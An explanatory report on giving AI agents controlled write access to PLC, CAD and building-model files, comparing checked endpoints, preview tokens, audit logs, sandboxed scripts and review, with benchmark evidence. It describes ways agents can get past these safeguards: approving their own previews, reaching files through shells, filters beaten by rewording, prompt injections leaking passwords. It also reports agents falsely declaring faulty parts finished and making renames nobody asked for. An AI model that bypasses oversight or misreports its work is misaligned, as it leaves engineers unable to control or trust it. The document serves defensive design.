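A community server for TIA Portal already works in a similar way. A developer known as Czarnak publishes it on GitHub, along with a plugin for the coding program Claude Code. SkillsMP's *tia-portal-mcp* is the plugin's instruction file for agents that use the server, and Ecosyste.ms' *totally-integrated-claude* (2026) reproduces the plugin's description. Every tool that writes has a matching preview tool. To change a tag, an agent calls `preview_update_tag` and then `update_tag`. Agents follow the same two steps to create and delete tags, edit program blocks, add network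 devices, and open, save and close the project.

The preview returns a summary of the change, a hash of the current state and a `safetyToken`. The write call must include that token and the setting `confirm: true`. The server accepts each token only once and only for a short time, and it ties the token to the target, the requested input, the project path and the current project state. Each of these properties rules out a particular mistake:

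| Property of the token | Request that the server refuses |
|---|---|
| Tied to the target | The agent previews a change to valve 101 and applies it to valve 102 |
| Tied to the input | The agent previews one name and submits another |
| Tied to the project path | The agent previews the change in a test copy and applies it to the original |
| Tied to the project state | A colleague edits the project after the preview |
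| Single use | The agent gets no reply to a write that succeeded, and sends it again |
| Short-lived | The agent tries to apply yesterday's preview |

If the server works as its documentation describes, the agent therefore applies the same change that the preview showed. The project is new and little used. The developer created the plugin's repository on 9 April 2026, and it had three stars on GitHub in early May.

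The token doesn't prove that a person has seen the preview. The instruction file says the model should show the preview to the user and confirm the user's intent, but the model receives the token from the server and can write `confirm: true` itself without doing either. In Claude Code, the plugin also runs a script that blocks any write without `confirm: true` and a token, but the agent can supply both without a person. The host may still ask the user before each call, unless the user has switched that off. `delete_tag` follows the same protocol as `update_tag`, so a deletion needs a further approval from outside the model.

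In the recommended workflow, the agent runs the compile check after the write. This complies with Siemens' ban on compiling inside a transaction, but a faulty block can enter the project and stay there until someone repairs it. The protocol is also slow for long lists. If the hash covers the whole project, each rename invalidates every other open preview, so the agent would have to preview and apply 400 renames one at a time. The developer recommends scripts for bulk changes instead.

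### Why the agent must not hold the credentials

Those scripts use the same Siemens programming interface as the server but don't need a preview or a token. Pinto and colleagues likewise found with CodeGen that restricting one tool had little effect if another let the agent do the same things. So the agent must not have the credentials or the Windows account that can open the project.

In TIA Portal, a user has to belong to the Windows group `Siemens TIA Openness` to use the programming interface, according to Glama's *TIA-Portal MCP-Server*, the instructions for another community server. An agent with a shell under the engineer's account has the same group membership. A project password may not keep the agent out, because in recent versions a program can log in to a protected project as the current Windows user without entering a password, according to *TIA Portal Openness C#*.

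A firm can separate the two by giving the server its own Windows account. That account should belong to the group and have write access to the project folder, and the agent's account should have neither the membership nor the access. The agent's account also shouldn't be able to change the server's program or settings. This is harder to set up on a single workstation, because a host that starts the server itself normally runs it under the same account as the agent. It may be easier to run the agent in a virtual machine or on another computer, where it can reach only the server, over the network.

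If the project has a password, the server should fetch it from a password store. A password in the model's context can end up in a saved conversation, or a prompt injection can get the model to send it somewhere.

### What the change log records

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations is a useful model for the change log. It sets the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration trusts electronic records and signatures, such as a drug manufacturer's. The water works doesn't have to follow it. Section 11.10(e), in eCFR's *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail to "independently record" when operators create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure what was there before, and the firm must keep the trail at least as long as the records.

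Buta, writing on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, complains that many teams reduce the clause to logging who changed what and when. Buta thinks the word "secure" and the ban on obscuring earlier information carry most of the regulatory weight. For an agent's change log, it is just as important that the record be independent of the agent. The server has to write the log because an agent's own summary may leave out a failed attempt or describe a change that never happened.

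For the rename, a complete entry could look like this:

| Field | Example | Reason for recording it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 1047 | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing entry |
| Times | Received 10:46:12, finished 10:46:13 | Part 11 requires the date and time |
| Requester | Engineer's account, agent's account, model version | An account alone doesn't show whether a person or an agent acted |
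| Task | Valve renaming, area A2 | Lets someone find or reverse all changes from one job |
| Operation | `rename_tag`, version 1.3 | The checks may differ between versions |
| Inputs | The arguments exactly as received | Shows what the agent asked for |
| Object | Internal number of the tag | The name is the very thing that changes |
| Values before and after | `V101_OPN`, `A2_V101_OpenCmd` | Keeps the earlier information visible |
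| State hashes | Before and after the change | Reveals later edits that bypassed the endpoint |
| Checks | Result of each check | Shows what the server tested and what it didn't |
| Approval | Not required | For a deletion: who approved it, when, and what they saw |
| Outcome | Committed | Other values are refused, rolled back and unknown |
| Previous entry | Hash of entry 1046 | Makes it harder to alter the log unnoticed |

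For a deletion, the values before the change must include everything an engineer needs to restore the tag. The approval field can follow section 11.50 of the same rule, which requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval.

Part 11.10(e) applies to actions that create, modify or delete records, so it arguably doesn't cover a request that the server rejected. The change log should include rejected requests anyway, because they can reveal problems that wouldn't show up in a log of successful changes. For example, an agent that asks five times to edit the hardware settings during a renaming job may have misunderstood the task or may be following a prompt injection.

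Refusals also help the people who maintain the endpoints. Pinto and colleagues search CodeGen's logs for tool calls that keep failing, because these often point to an unclear input schema. The log should also include human refusals, and Madatha records each one with the time and the reviewer's identity. Refused inputs may contain hidden instructions, so an agent that reads the log should treat its contents as unchecked input.

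Madatha describes an audit log with a hash on every line and calls it hash-chained, but the published checking procedure only compares each line with its own hash. It would miss a deleted line, or a changed line whose hash had been recomputed. If each entry also contains the hash of the one before it, removing or altering an entry breaks the link to the next. But someone who can rewrite the entire file can still recompute every hash from the altered entry onwards. The firm should therefore keep a copy of the log, or at least of its latest hash, on a machine that neither the agent nor the server's ordinary users can write to.

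The server in the example logs the attempt before the commit and the outcome afterwards. If it logged only after the commit, a power cut between the two would leave an unrecorded change. If the log shows an attempt without an outcome, the engineer should check which name the tag has. If the server can't write to the log, it should refuse the rename.

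## The case for giving the agent wider access

A checked endpoint does only what its developer built it to do. Suppose the water works has `rename_tag` and `delete_tag`, and the owner asks for a list of valves whose program could switch on the open and close commands at the same time. Neither endpoint can produce this list, so the agent has to wait until someone builds and tests another one. An agent with script access could start straight away.

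People who favour wider access mostly accept that language models make mistakes and need safeguards. They would isolate the agent's copy of the files, test the result and have an engineer review it before the merge, instead of checking each change as the agent makes it.

### Work that no list of endpoints covers

Autodesk's first public Revit server had seven tools, far fewer than the number of functions in a large design program. *Control Blender 3D using Gemini/LLMs via Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes connecting Google's Gemini models to the 3D program Blender, which has "thousands of Blender operators", or built-in commands. Instead of building a tool for each one, the developer lets the agent search for an operator, look up its inputs and run it. This covers nearly everything, but nobody has written checks for each operator.

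Even a very long list would leave out most combinations. The old tag names in the water works are unreliable, so a careful engineer would take the new names from the electrical wiring list, a spreadsheet that gives the valve and signal for each terminal. A script can do the same:

```
for tag in project.tags:
    if tag.address is in the wiring list:
        valve, signal = wiring list entry for tag.address
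        new_names[tag] = area of valve + "_" + valve + "_" + signal

for valve in wiring list:
    if valve does not have exactly four new names:
        report valve
```

The designer of `rename_tag` had no reason to think about spreadsheets. The second loop also finds any valve with a missing or duplicated signal. `rename_tag` can't do this because it handles one tag at a time, so with separate calls the model would have to keep track of all 100 valves itself.

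Users ask for features that developers haven't planned. In *Rhino MCP Server*, a thread on the forum of the software company McNeel, a user argues that agents need to understand layouts, the drawing sheets in a Rhino file, to be useful in practice. The reply is that this is a good point and will need some thought. A user who needs layouts now can wait for a better tool or let the agent try a script.

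### Working on a copy and reviewing the result

For the water works, the procedure could look like this:

1. An engineer saves the project and notes its version.
2. The firm puts a copy on a virtual machine with its own installation of TIA Portal. The machine can't reach the controllers or the folder that holds the original.
3. The agent writes and runs scripts on the copy, compiles the project and corrects its own errors.
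4. A program that the agent can't edit compiles the result again and compares it with the original.
5. The engineer reviews the comparison and accepts or rejects the work.
6. If she accepts it, she merges it into the original and keeps the previous version.

The agent works on a copy of the project, which can be broken while the work is in progress. For example, the agent can swap two names without a special endpoint, by leaving references dangling for a minute. If an attempt fails completely, the engineer discards the copy and makes another.

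The engineer also sees all 400 names together. If the agent has confused valves 101 and 102, each rename may be valid by itself, but the two names look wrong when compared with the wiring list.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the general argument for letting an agent act first and checking afterwards, which they called "post-facto validation". They built a runtime, a program that executes the agent's actions. Because people often struggle to understand code before it runs, they want people to judge its output instead. They write that tasting a cake is probably better than checking its recipe, but that checking the process might be preferable for an audit report.

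Engineers can review some engineering files by checking the output, but this is harder for others. An engineer can rotate a CAD part on the screen and measure the hole. A PLC program may compile and behave correctly for months, then fail when two valves close in an unusual order. Reviewing its output would catch this fault only if the engineer simulated that order, so someone probably has to read the program as well.

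GoEX relies on undo and on what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement. It can undo changes to files in two ways:

- Reversal: the model writes an action that undoes the first one. GoEX tries both on a duplicate of the folder and checks whether the contents match the starting state.
- Versioning: GoEX keeps earlier versions in Git and restores one when needed.

Versioning is safer than reversal for an engineering file, because under reversal the model writes both the undo action and the test for it. However, restoring an old version also removes any changes colleagues have made since then.

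Damage confinement is for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. The user limits the harm in advance, for example by letting the agent read emails but not send them. Loading a program onto a running controller also cannot be undone, so the virtual machine in the example has no connection to the plant.

In GoEX, Patil and colleagues present a design and working software. The approach's central claim, that people find more mistakes in results than in proposed actions, is plausible, but the paper includes no experiment to test it.

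### What PTC, McNeel and Siemens offer

PTC, which makes the CAD system Onshape, wants agents to write programs that engineers can reuse. On 13 August 2026, PTC (2026) announced an MCP server for FeatureScript, Onshape's own programming language. David Katzman, who runs Onshape, calls the idea "text-to-code-to-CAD". The model writes a new CAD feature instead of drawing a part. For example, the feature might cut the mounting holes for a particular family of pumps. Engineers can then reuse it without a language model.

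This resembles Clark and Wilson's certified procedures, because a team can read and test the feature once, and afterwards the same code runs every time. But PTC advertises that engineers need no programming experience. An engineer who can't read FeatureScript can only judge the shapes the feature produces, and a feature that works for six pumps may fail on the seventh. PTC claims that AI helps test and refine each feature until it works as intended, but gives no figures.

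McNeel's MCP platform gives agents access to Rhino itself, a 3D modelling program popular with architects and product designers. A chatbot can create geometry, run commands and scripts, and build programs in Grasshopper, Rhino's visual programming environment. McNeel's *RhinoCode Command Line Interface* describes a utility that runs scripts inside an open copy of Rhino, once someone has started Rhino's script server. An agent with a shell on the same computer could use the utility without going through MCP.

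McNeel offers the safeguards that programmers use. It says script authors can step through code line by line, write regression tests to check that old functions still work after a change, and publish finished scripts as Rhino commands. Early users disagree about how well the agent connection works so far. One who works mostly in Rhino's script editor reports in *Rhino MCP Server* that the tools already do more than he had dreamed of, while another finds the workflow not yet good enough for commercial work.

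Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent plans and carries out a whole task, then corrects its own output until the work is what Siemens calls "ready for review". Siemens' *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) lists PLC code, operator screens, test logic, drive settings, network layouts and bulk hardware import from a spreadsheet among the agent's tasks. Covering all of these would take a long list of narrow endpoints.

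Siemens also claims up to 80% higher solution quality and 50% greater engineering efficiency, but defines neither measure. The company does not say whether Eigen edits projects with scripts or narrow internal tools, or whether it works on a copy. Eigen is therefore an example of reviewing finished work, but may not be an example of script access.

### Do agents work better in code?

The best-known research behind this view is on CodeAct, a method in which every action is Python code. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared it with tool calls in JSON and plain text. They expected code to do better because models are trained on a great deal of it, and because a program can store results, loop over a list and pass one tool's output to the next.

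"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, such as planning a trip, and allowed ten turns per task. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks when it called tools by writing code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with code and more than 7.5 with the other formats. Weaker models didn't always benefit from code. Claude Instant solved 20.7% with code and 31.7% with JSON.

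These models are very old, and later results are more mixed. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models on 309 tasks from a standard benchmark. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the models. The other three, all from OpenAI, did 20 to 27 percentage points worse with code because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python couldn't run. This put code slightly behind on average, at 77.0% compared with 78.6% for JSON. The functions in this test only returned their own inputs, so the test measures whether a model fills in a call correctly and is only weak evidence of whether the work would succeed.

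Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, used simulated tools whose state really changed, and judged success by inspecting that state. Rai, an independent researcher, published the test plan before running the main comparison. Three models each attempted 119 tasks, with separate MCP calls and then with scripts:

| Model | Success with separate calls | Success with scripts | Success with scripts, return values not described |
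|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Gemma's small gain from scripts could be chance. As the last column shows, two of the models did much worse when the tool descriptions left out what each tool returns, probably because a script has to handle a result that the model hasn't seen yet. An agent that makes separate calls can look at each result before it continues.

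The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents with separate calls received descriptions of all 42 tools at once, while the script-writing agents searched for the ones they needed. When a small helper model chose the tools for both groups, Qwen still did much better with scripts (98.3% versus 82.4%). The other two models also did better with scripts, but the evidence for them was weaker, since the 119 tasks came from only 21 templates.

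In all three comparisons, the programs called functions that somebody had written and described in advance, which weakens the comparisons as evidence for script access. They show that code can be a good way to combine such functions, but they would support a program that calls `rename_tag` 400 times just as well as one that rewrites the project file.

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with either their usual tools, a shell with tools for reading files, or a single tool that runs any code. The agents attempted 100 repair tasks from existing software projects and a set of computing tasks. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points between the tool sets. The single tool was cheaper in three of the four combinations of agent and task type, though clearly cheaper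 in only two.

Specialised tools used to matter more. Yang and colleagues recall that SWE-agent, an early programming agent, scored 10.7 points higher with specialised commands than with a plain shell. Mini-SWE-agent, a later program of about 100 lines with only a shell, solved more than 74% of a widely used set of programming tasks. Newer models seem able to do without specialised tools, at least for software.

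These results support wider access, but supporters of checked endpoints want them to prevent bad changes, not to make agents more capable. A test of whether the agent repaired a bug can miss other changes it made. None of the four studies used CAD models, building models or PLC projects. Software projects are probably the easiest case for wider access because they are text and often come with automatic tests.

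### What a firm has to accept

Someone has to review a large result. If each of the 400 tags appears in seven places, the comparison contains 400 new names and 2,800 updated references, and one accidental change is easy to miss among them. A comparison program can help by grouping the expected changes and listing only the rest individually. If it reports "400 renames, 2,800 updated references, 3 other changes", the engineer can concentrate on the three. This works for renaming because a correct rename is easy to define. If the task is to tidy up the valve program, nobody can list the expected changes in advance, so the engineer has to read most of it.

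The engineer can instead read the forty-line script, which is less work than reviewing 3,200 changes. But reading the script won't reveal a mistake in the wiring list, so the engineer should still check a sample of the result.

Blender publishes an example of how a change can look harmless in a list. It asked an agent to correct typos in a scene's component names. The agent changed `LGT-Lights` to `LGT-lights`, which fits the request, but it also changed `GRP-rocks` to `GRP-pebbles` because the scene contained only pebbles. "Rocks" wasn't a typo, though the new name may well be better. In a PLC project, an extra rename like this could disconnect a control-room display that still uses the old name.

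Design files are also hard to compare and merge. TIA Portal's text export makes this much easier for PLC code, but many CAD programs save parts in binary formats that ordinary comparison tools can't read. With building models, if a team detaches the agent's copy from the shared model, as Internet für Architekten recommends for both Revit and Archicad, someone has to transfer the accepted changes back.

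A colleague may also have edited the original in the meantime. The firm can prevent this by locking the project while the agent works, but that holds everyone else up. Otherwise, it can merge the two versions by hand or rerun the reviewed script on a fresh copy of the current project, which is an advantage of having a script. After a rerun, the engineer has to check the new result, because the script may behave differently on changed data.

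The copy must also be isolated. If the agent runs under the engineer's account, a script meant to edit `project_copy` can usually also open the original or send the whole project over the internet. Blender warns that its MCP server runs the model's code "without any guards in place" against deleting data or sending it elsewhere. It recommends using a virtual machine or a computer without access to sensitive information, but leaves users to set this up.

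That work can be considerable. For each run, Yang and colleagues gave the agent a temporary layer over a read-only copy of the software project and discarded the layer afterwards. They also removed the project's Git history so that the agent couldn't look up the correct answer. Patil and colleagues recommend giving the agent's container only the files it needs and restricting its network access. They point out that isolation alone doesn't ensure that the result is what the user wanted. Isolation protects the original from a bad script only until an engineer merges the result.

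### Programs that can only call checked endpoints

A design between the two views lets the agent write a program but gives that program no direct access to the file. It runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where the only useful things it can call are checked endpoints. For the water works, such a program could look like this, shortened to two renames:

```js
async () => {
  const newNames = {
    "V101_OPN": "A2_V101_OpenCmd",
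    "VLV_207_Open": "A3_V207_OpenCmd"
  };
  for (const tag in newNames) {
    await plc.renameTag({ tag, newName: newNames[tag] });
  }

  const unused = await plc.findUnusedTags();
  for (const tag of unused) {
    await plc.deleteTag({ tag });
  }
};
```

The agent can use loops, conditions and stored results, and the endpoint still checks every rename. This can also greatly reduce the text that passes through the model, which matters for large batches.

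Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* explains how to build such a system for a collection of documents. The developer writes a connector, which lists the methods that the program may call and the inputs each one accepts. The software checks the inputs before it runs a method. The developer can mark a method `requiresApproval` and add a `revert` function that undoes it. With a connector for the PLC project, the program above would run as follows:

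1. The renames run immediately, and the software records each call and its result.
2. At the first `deleteTag`, the software stores the method and its inputs as a pending action and stops the program. The approval can wait, because the software saves its state.
3. An engineer sees which tag the program wants to delete, and approves or rejects it.
4. If she approves, the software starts the program again from the top. For calls that have already finished, it returns the recorded results without running them again. When it reaches the approved deletion, it carries it out.
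5. The program continues to the next deletion and stops again.

If the engineer rejects a deletion, the program ends. The renames have already happened by then, so she has to decide whether to keep them or have the software undo them with their `revert` functions. Twelve deletions would also interrupt her twelve times, unless the developer provides a method that takes the whole list, and people may read the twelfth request less carefully than the first.

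Recorded results can be out of date when they are replayed. If a colleague starts using one of the tags overnight, the program still has yesterday's answer from `findUnusedTags`, so the `deleteTag` endpoint has to check that the tag is still unused at the moment of deletion. Cloudflare's input check wouldn't catch this, because the tag's name is still valid text. The program also has to make the same calls in the same order each time, or the recorded results won't match the calls.

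IBM's agent CUGA scans the code it generates for calls to sensitive tools before running any of it (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026, *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*). If it finds one, it waits for a person to confirm, unless someone has configured automatic approval. In the paper's demonstration, a reworded request gets past an earlier filter and the agent writes code to delete a database, but the scan finds the call and CUGA stops before running the code.

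If the pause comes early, nothing has changed yet, so a rejection leaves no half-finished job. But the engineer has less information to judge by. A scan of the program above would find `deleteTag` but not which tags it will delete, because the program works out the list as it runs. A simple scan could also miss a call whose name the program assembles from pieces. Cloudflare's method avoids both problems by stopping the call itself. A firm could use both methods, with the scan as an early warning.

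Shlomov and colleagues report large improvements from their system as a whole. On 26 office tasks, for example, it raised the open model GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 49.2% to 82.3%. But the five policies they describe for these tasks consist of instructions and warnings about unreliable tools. None makes the agent pause for approval, so the improvement doesn't show how well the approval step works.

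These designs depend on the sandbox having no other way to reach the file. A gap in the sandbox would give the restricted program the same access as an ordinary script. Rai mentions research by Felendler and colleagues that found this style of tool use produces savings but also gives attackers more places to get in.

They also don't solve the original problem of coverage, because the program can combine `renameTag` and `deleteTag` in any way but can't read the wiring list until someone adds a method for that. One answer is to let the agent write the missing method on an isolated copy. The automation team then reviews and tests it, and adds it to the connector if it works. PTC's reusable features and McNeel's published commands already turn scripts into permanent tools in much the same way. The owner of the water works would still have to wait the first time, but probably not as long as if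 the team wrote the method from scratch.

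## What the checks catch, what they miss and what never reaches them

Both views depend on checks, but they differ on how much to trust a passed check and whether every change goes through the checks.

### What a passed check establishes

Checks differ in how much they establish. In this table, the weakest comes first:

| A pass establishes | Typical test | Who has to supply the rule |
|---|---|---|
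| Well-formed input | Schema validation of the agent's call | The endpoint's developer |
| Intact references | A search for missing or duplicate tags | The endpoint's developer |
| A clean compile or design-rule check | The PLC compiler, or spacing rules for a circuit board | The software vendor or the trade |
| A stated requirement met | A measurement, a simulation or a test with expected outputs | Someone who knows this plant or part |
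| The engineer's intention served | The judgement of the person who wanted the change | Nobody can write it down completely |

A vendor can build the schema, reference and compile checks once and sell them to every customer, because they work the same way on every project. A requirement check takes more work, because someone has to state what each plant must do in a form that a program can test.

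*CADEngBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that write CAD programs, applies its tests in a similar order. It first tests whether the program runs, then checks the geometry and then the requirements. After that it tests how the part behaves when its parameters change, and finally it runs a finite element analysis, which calculates how the part responds to loads.

Passing a weak check is poor evidence that a design would pass a stronger one. On the real-world designs in *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026), only 17% of Gemini 3 Flash's programs failed to run, the lowest rate of any model, but its designs scored among the worst for their features. MiniMax's programs failed 81% of the time, but the few that ran got the best scores on three of the five feature questions. The comparison somewhat favors MiniMax because the scores cover only programs that ran, which may have been for easier tasks. The scores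 also came from a language model.

### Two swapped valves

Suppose the water works installs a new terminal module, and the agent has to enter new addresses for valves 101 and 102. It confuses the two valves and gives each one the other's addresses, including those of the tags for closing the valves. In the table, `%Q` marks an output from the controller and `%I` an input to it.

| Tag | Correct address | Address the agent enters |
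|---|---|---|
| `A2_V101_OpenCmd` | `%Q8.0` | `%Q8.2` |
| `A2_V101_IsOpen` | `%I8.0` | `%I8.2` |
| `A2_V102_OpenCmd` | `%Q8.2` | `%Q8.0` |
| `A2_V102_IsOpen` | `%I8.2` | `%I8.0` |

The schema check passes because every address has the right form. The reference check passes because every name is unique, every address belongs to exactly one tag, and every tag the program uses still exists. The project compiles without a warning because all the signals are on/off values and all the addresses exist.

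An engineer loads the project. When the program switches on `A2_V101_OpenCmd`, valve 102 opens.

Many PLC programs wait for a switch to confirm that a valve has opened, which guards against a stuck valve but doesn't catch this mistake. Valve 102's switch sends its signal to an address that the program now reads as `A2_V101_IsOpen`, so the program carries on as if valve 101 had opened. The mistake would be easier to detect if the agent had swapped only the two open commands, because the expected signal would never arrive and the program could raise an alarm.

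A requirement check could catch a wrong address if the server has the electrical wiring list. The endpoint can then compare each new address with the list and refuse any change that doesn't match. But the list may also be wrong, for example because an electrician connected the cables differently on site and nobody updated it. The project then matches the list, but the plant still opens the wrong valve. To find that fault, someone has to stand by the valves while a colleague switches on one command at a time.

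### The SWE-agent experiment

The best-known evidence that simple checks help agents comes from ordinary programming. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave a language model an edit command that replaces a range of lines in a file and then runs a linter, a program that looks for syntax errors and similar mistakes. If the linter finds a serious error, the command discards the edit, shows the agent the error and prompts it to try again.

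The researchers tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bug-fixing tasks from Python projects:

| Editing tools | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Edit command with the syntax check | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the check | 15.0% |
| No edit command, so the agent edits through the shell | 10.3% |

With the check, the agent completed nine more of the 300 tasks, though part of that difference could be chance. The edit command made a larger difference, perhaps because it shows the agent the changed lines immediately, while a shell command may change a file and print nothing.

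The check rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks. It keeps broken edits out of the file, but doesn't correct whatever confusion produced them. An agent that started an edit eventually got one accepted 90.5% of the time, but this fell to 57.2% after a first rejection.

The check also can't catch code that is valid but wrong. Yang and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, sort 248 unsolved tasks by cause of failure. GPT-4o attributed about half (52.0%) to code that either didn't fix the problem or fixed it too narrowly, and a further 23.4% to failed edits that piled up even with the check in place.

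*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) describes a JavaScript version of the same idea. It also notes that the original linter detects some references to undefined variables, which makes the linter a partial reference check.

GPT-4 Turbo is a very old model. Newer models can do well with little more than a shell, as mini-SWE-agent showed, so a syntax check probably adds less to their success rate. The check is still worth having for an engineering file, since colleagues use the same project and shouldn't find it broken because an agent is halfway through a repair.

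### How often valid results are wrong

Two studies from late 2026, one of PLC programs and one of CAD parts, measured how many results passed a formal check and how many were correct.

*Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 301 PLC programming tasks, each with a written requirement and a hidden reference program. A PLC repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs, and each such cycle is called a scan. The researchers gave the generated program and the reference program the same inputs and compared all outputs after every scan.

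Across eight models and four ways of generating code, 83.99% of the 9,632 attempts compiled, but only 72.07% behaved correctly. The gap is 11.92 percentage points, so about one in seven programs that compiled was wrong. It widened with the length of the reference program when the models wrote the code directly:

| Lines in the reference program | Compiled | Behaved correctly | Gap in percentage points | Wrong among those that compiled |
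|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 90.83% | 87.17% | 3.67 | 4% |
| 21–40 | 88.62% | 80.43% | 8.19 | 9% |
| 41–80 | 72.92% | 54.63% | 18.29 | 25% |
| More than 80 | 72.69% | 48.61% | 24.07 | 33% |

The longest reference program has only 170 lines. A clean compile is fairly good evidence that a very short program is correct, but poor evidence for a long one. This gives some support to narrow endpoints, because a small change leaves less room for mistakes that still compile.

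One failure shows how such a program gets past the compiler. The task was a shift register, a row of four on/off values. On each pulse, every value should move one place along and a new one should enter at the front. GPT-4o's program wrote the new value into the first place before copying the old one into the second, so the new value ended up in all four. Starting from 1111 with a new 0, the outputs should have been 0111 but were 0000. A reset two scans later corrected the outputs, and they were still correct when the test ended.

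A check of only the end of that test would have found nothing wrong. The researchers measured how common this is, using 157 failures from five models. Comparing only the last scan missed 98 of them. Comparing every fifth scan missed 34, though the share missed ranged from 12% to 28% depending on the starting scan. This weakens the case for judging a PLC program by its output alone.

The benchmark required outputs to match exactly, so a harmless rounding difference counted as a failure. But half the tasks ran for 15 scans or fewer, and a program that passed could still fail in a situation the tests didn't include.

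*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) asked models to build 13 CAD parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes, from written descriptions. The models wrote Python code, and geometry software checked each part's dimensions, hole positions and volume against fixed tolerances. Each of four models attempted every part three times, which gave 156 attempts for each way of working.

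When the models had one try and no measurements, they declared the part finished in 98% of attempts, and 64% of those claims were correct. In 22 attempts (14.1%), the model declared a part finished that was a valid solid but had at least one wrong property. These silent failures made up roughly 18% of the valid parts that the models declared finished.

The models' stated confidence did not help find the errors. DeepSeek V3.2's confidence averaged 0.99, but it got 36% of its parts right.

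Rodrigues and colleagues then let the models revise their code and see the measurements of each version. The software returned only these measurements, not the tolerances or whether the part passed. It also rejected "done" until the agent had seen measurements of its final code. Silent failures fell from 22 to 5 (3.2%), and 96% of completion claims were now correct.

To find out which part of the change had helped, the researchers repeated the test with the same measurements but without the stricter rule about claiming completion, and there were 14 silent failures. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rule rather than from access to the measurements. This fits the argument that a server should enforce such rules. A similar rule would be easy to add elsewhere. For example, an endpoint for closing a job could refuse to close it until the agent has read back the current addresses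 of every tag it changed.

Both studies are limited evidence about the water works. The models wrote new programs and parts from a description, whereas a renaming agent edits an existing project in a very restricted way, so its error rate should be lower. The CAD tasks were also few and simple. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most successful of the four models, got all of them right once it had the measurements. Stronger models would presumably do so too, but real assemblies are much harder than a flange.

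### Requirements that miss the intention

The CAD study also shows where requirement checks fail. A mechanical engineer, who was a co-author but hadn't written the tasks or the grading software, judged 81 of the parts without seeing the software's results. The engineer's judgments differed from those results on 14 parts, and 10 of those differences came from a single L-shaped bracket.

The description gave the bracket a base of 60 × 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick. The software treated the wall as standing on the base, which makes the bracket 40 mm deep. The engineer assumed the wall was attached to the outside of the base, which makes it 48 mm deep. Rodrigues and colleagues think standard practice favours 40 mm, but an agent could build either version, measure it correctly and still deliver a part that doesn't fit. Asking the person who needs the bracket would quickly settle which depth is right.

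Requirement checks can also be incomplete. Partway through the study, the researchers found that their grading software was too permissive and tightened it. When they regraded 519 results, 18 changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. Those changes exposed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set. The researchers were studying missed errors and still left gaps in their checks, so an automation team's first version is likely to have gaps too.

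BIMsmith's *Revit 2027* describes a small first-hand case involving building models. The team at BIMsmith, which runs a website where designers find building products, connected Claude to Revit and tried six jobs, including a building code check, a solar panel plan and a script update. None of the jobs changed the building model through the server.

In the code check, Claude reported that all five stairs in a classroom building broke the rules because each had 26 steps in a flight, above the maximum of 19. A team member thought that looked wrong and replied that the stairs had landings. Claude queried the model again and found that each stair had two flights of 13 steps with a landing between them, which is legal. It removed the finding and kept its four other findings. BIMsmith doesn't mention whether anyone checked those.

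The model's data and the count of 26 were both correct, but the agent had misunderstood what it was counting. An endpoint that validates inputs would accept such a query, and a read-only server can't prevent someone from acting on a wrong report. If an agent with write access had "corrected" the stairs, the new geometry might well have been valid.

The article is weak evidence about the server itself. Readers commented that they couldn't find a documented way to connect to it, and one suspected that BIMsmith had used an undisclosed preview or another company's connection. The mistake with the stairs could have happened with either.

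### Changes that never reach the endpoint

These checks work only on changes that go through them, and an agent with a shell or a stored password may be able to edit the file another way.

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials. They tested three programming agents in 13 configurations to establish whether the agent program makes each outcome possible and who has to take part, which could be the agent alone, the agent and the user, or the agent and a second model that reviews its requests.

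In OpenCode's Plan mode, the main agent can't use the normal tool for editing files, but it keeps its shell. The researchers found that the same 537 outcomes were possible in Plan mode as in the normal Build mode, and that a single agent could bring about every one of them without the user. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and it allowed 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in the default mode.

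In Codex, the permission setting mainly changed who had to agree. The agent could bring about 318 of the 597 possible outcomes alone with the "Ask for approval" setting, and all 599 with "Full Access".

These figures describe what an agent could do if it tried. They don't measure how often agents go beyond their task, and many of the 599 outcomes would be proper in some other job. But the method suits an engineering firm quite well. The owner of the water works could list far fewer outcomes, such as "a tag changes", "a tag disappears", "a new program reaches the controller" and "an entry vanishes from the change log", then check whether the agent can cause each one without the endpoint. Testing whether `rename_tag` rejects bad names doesn't cover this.

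*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this sort on two agent programs, LangChain's Deep Agents and Nous Research's Hermes Agent. The tests exposed a route through the shell that the rules for the file tool didn't cover. They also exposed a mismatch between a previewed change and the one the software applied. A token tied to the exact input should prevent that mismatch.

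### The PocketOS deletion

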